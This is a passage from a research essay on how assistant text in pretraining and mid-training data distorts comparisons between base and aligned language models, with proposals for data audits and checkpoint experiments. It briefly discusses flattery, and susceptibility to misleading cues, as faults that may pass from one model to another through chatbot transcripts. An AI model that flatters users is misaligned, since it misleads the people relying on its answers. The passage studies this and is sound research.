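The February 2024 version of OLMo-7B is the clearest example of a model whose developers say they left instruction data out of pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues chose it for that reason, noting that instruction data was becoming common in pretraining and that Llama 2 came with no such assurance. Their evidence is a public statement by OLMo's developers, which covers only instruction data added on purpose.

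The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* comes close to a model built to exclude assistant text, but its filter targeted text about AI. A chatbot answer copied onto a cooking site could pass through because it might not mention AI. Large recent base models whose training data is documented to contain no assistant text are hard to find.

### What a small gap can mean

Suppose a model meets a format 20% of the time after general pretraining, 60% after mid-training with instructions, and 80% after alignment training. If the developer releases the mid-trained version as the base model, the gap between the base and aligned models is 20 points. Measured from general pretraining, the gap is 60 points. The smaller figure correctly describes what alignment training added, but it understates how much the model had to learn to meet the format because it leaves out the 40 points gained during mid-training.

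The same problem affects comparisons of values. Some recent base models refuse nearly half of harmful requests. If they learned this from chatbot transcripts in their pretraining data, the refusals still came from training on judgements about good answers, but it was an earlier model that received that training.

Faults can also pass from one model to another this way, which is one possible reason the Qwen 2.5 base model followed misleading cues so readily. A small gap in flattery could therefore mean the base model had already learned to flatter.

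Claims about how little training a model needs may also be wrong. If a thousand examples turn a base model into an assistant, they may be bringing back behavior it learned in mid-training. But that would not easily explain why OLMo-7B improved after training on answers without requests.

A large gap can mislead in the opposite direction. GPT-3 and other older models were trained on less assistant text, but they were also weaker in other ways, which may explain some of their failures.

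### Records that would settle a case

A developer could answer many of these questions by publishing a list of the data used at each stage, with proportions. The list should include which text came from language models, and from which ones. Collection dates for web pages would also help, since a page saved in 2019 can't contain a ChatGPT answer.

Outsiders could check the list if they had a searchable copy of the training text. Maini and colleagues used a search tool to count harmful phrases per million tokens in their data, and proposed that every dataset come with a report of such counts. Researchers could count role labels, common refusals and phrases such as "as an AI language model" in the same way. A high count would be good evidence of contamination, but a low count would be weaker evidence of its absence, because most chatbot answers contain no such phrase.

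Records of the training text show what a model could have learned, but not how much the text affected it. To measure that effect, researchers need checkpoints from before and after mid-training. They could give both the same plain prompts and count how often each answers, stops and refuses. A large rise in one of these behaviors would show that it appeared during mid-training, but not which part of the data caused it.

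To identify the data responsible, a developer would need an experiment like the one in *Alignment Pretraining* that added documents late in training. The developer would run mid-training twice from the same checkpoint, once with the assistant-style text and once with other text of similar quality in its place, then give both models the same alignment training. Tice and colleagues report that one of their full training runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. If computing time is proportional to the number of tokens, repeating only the last 50 billion tokens would take about 1,800 GPU-hours.
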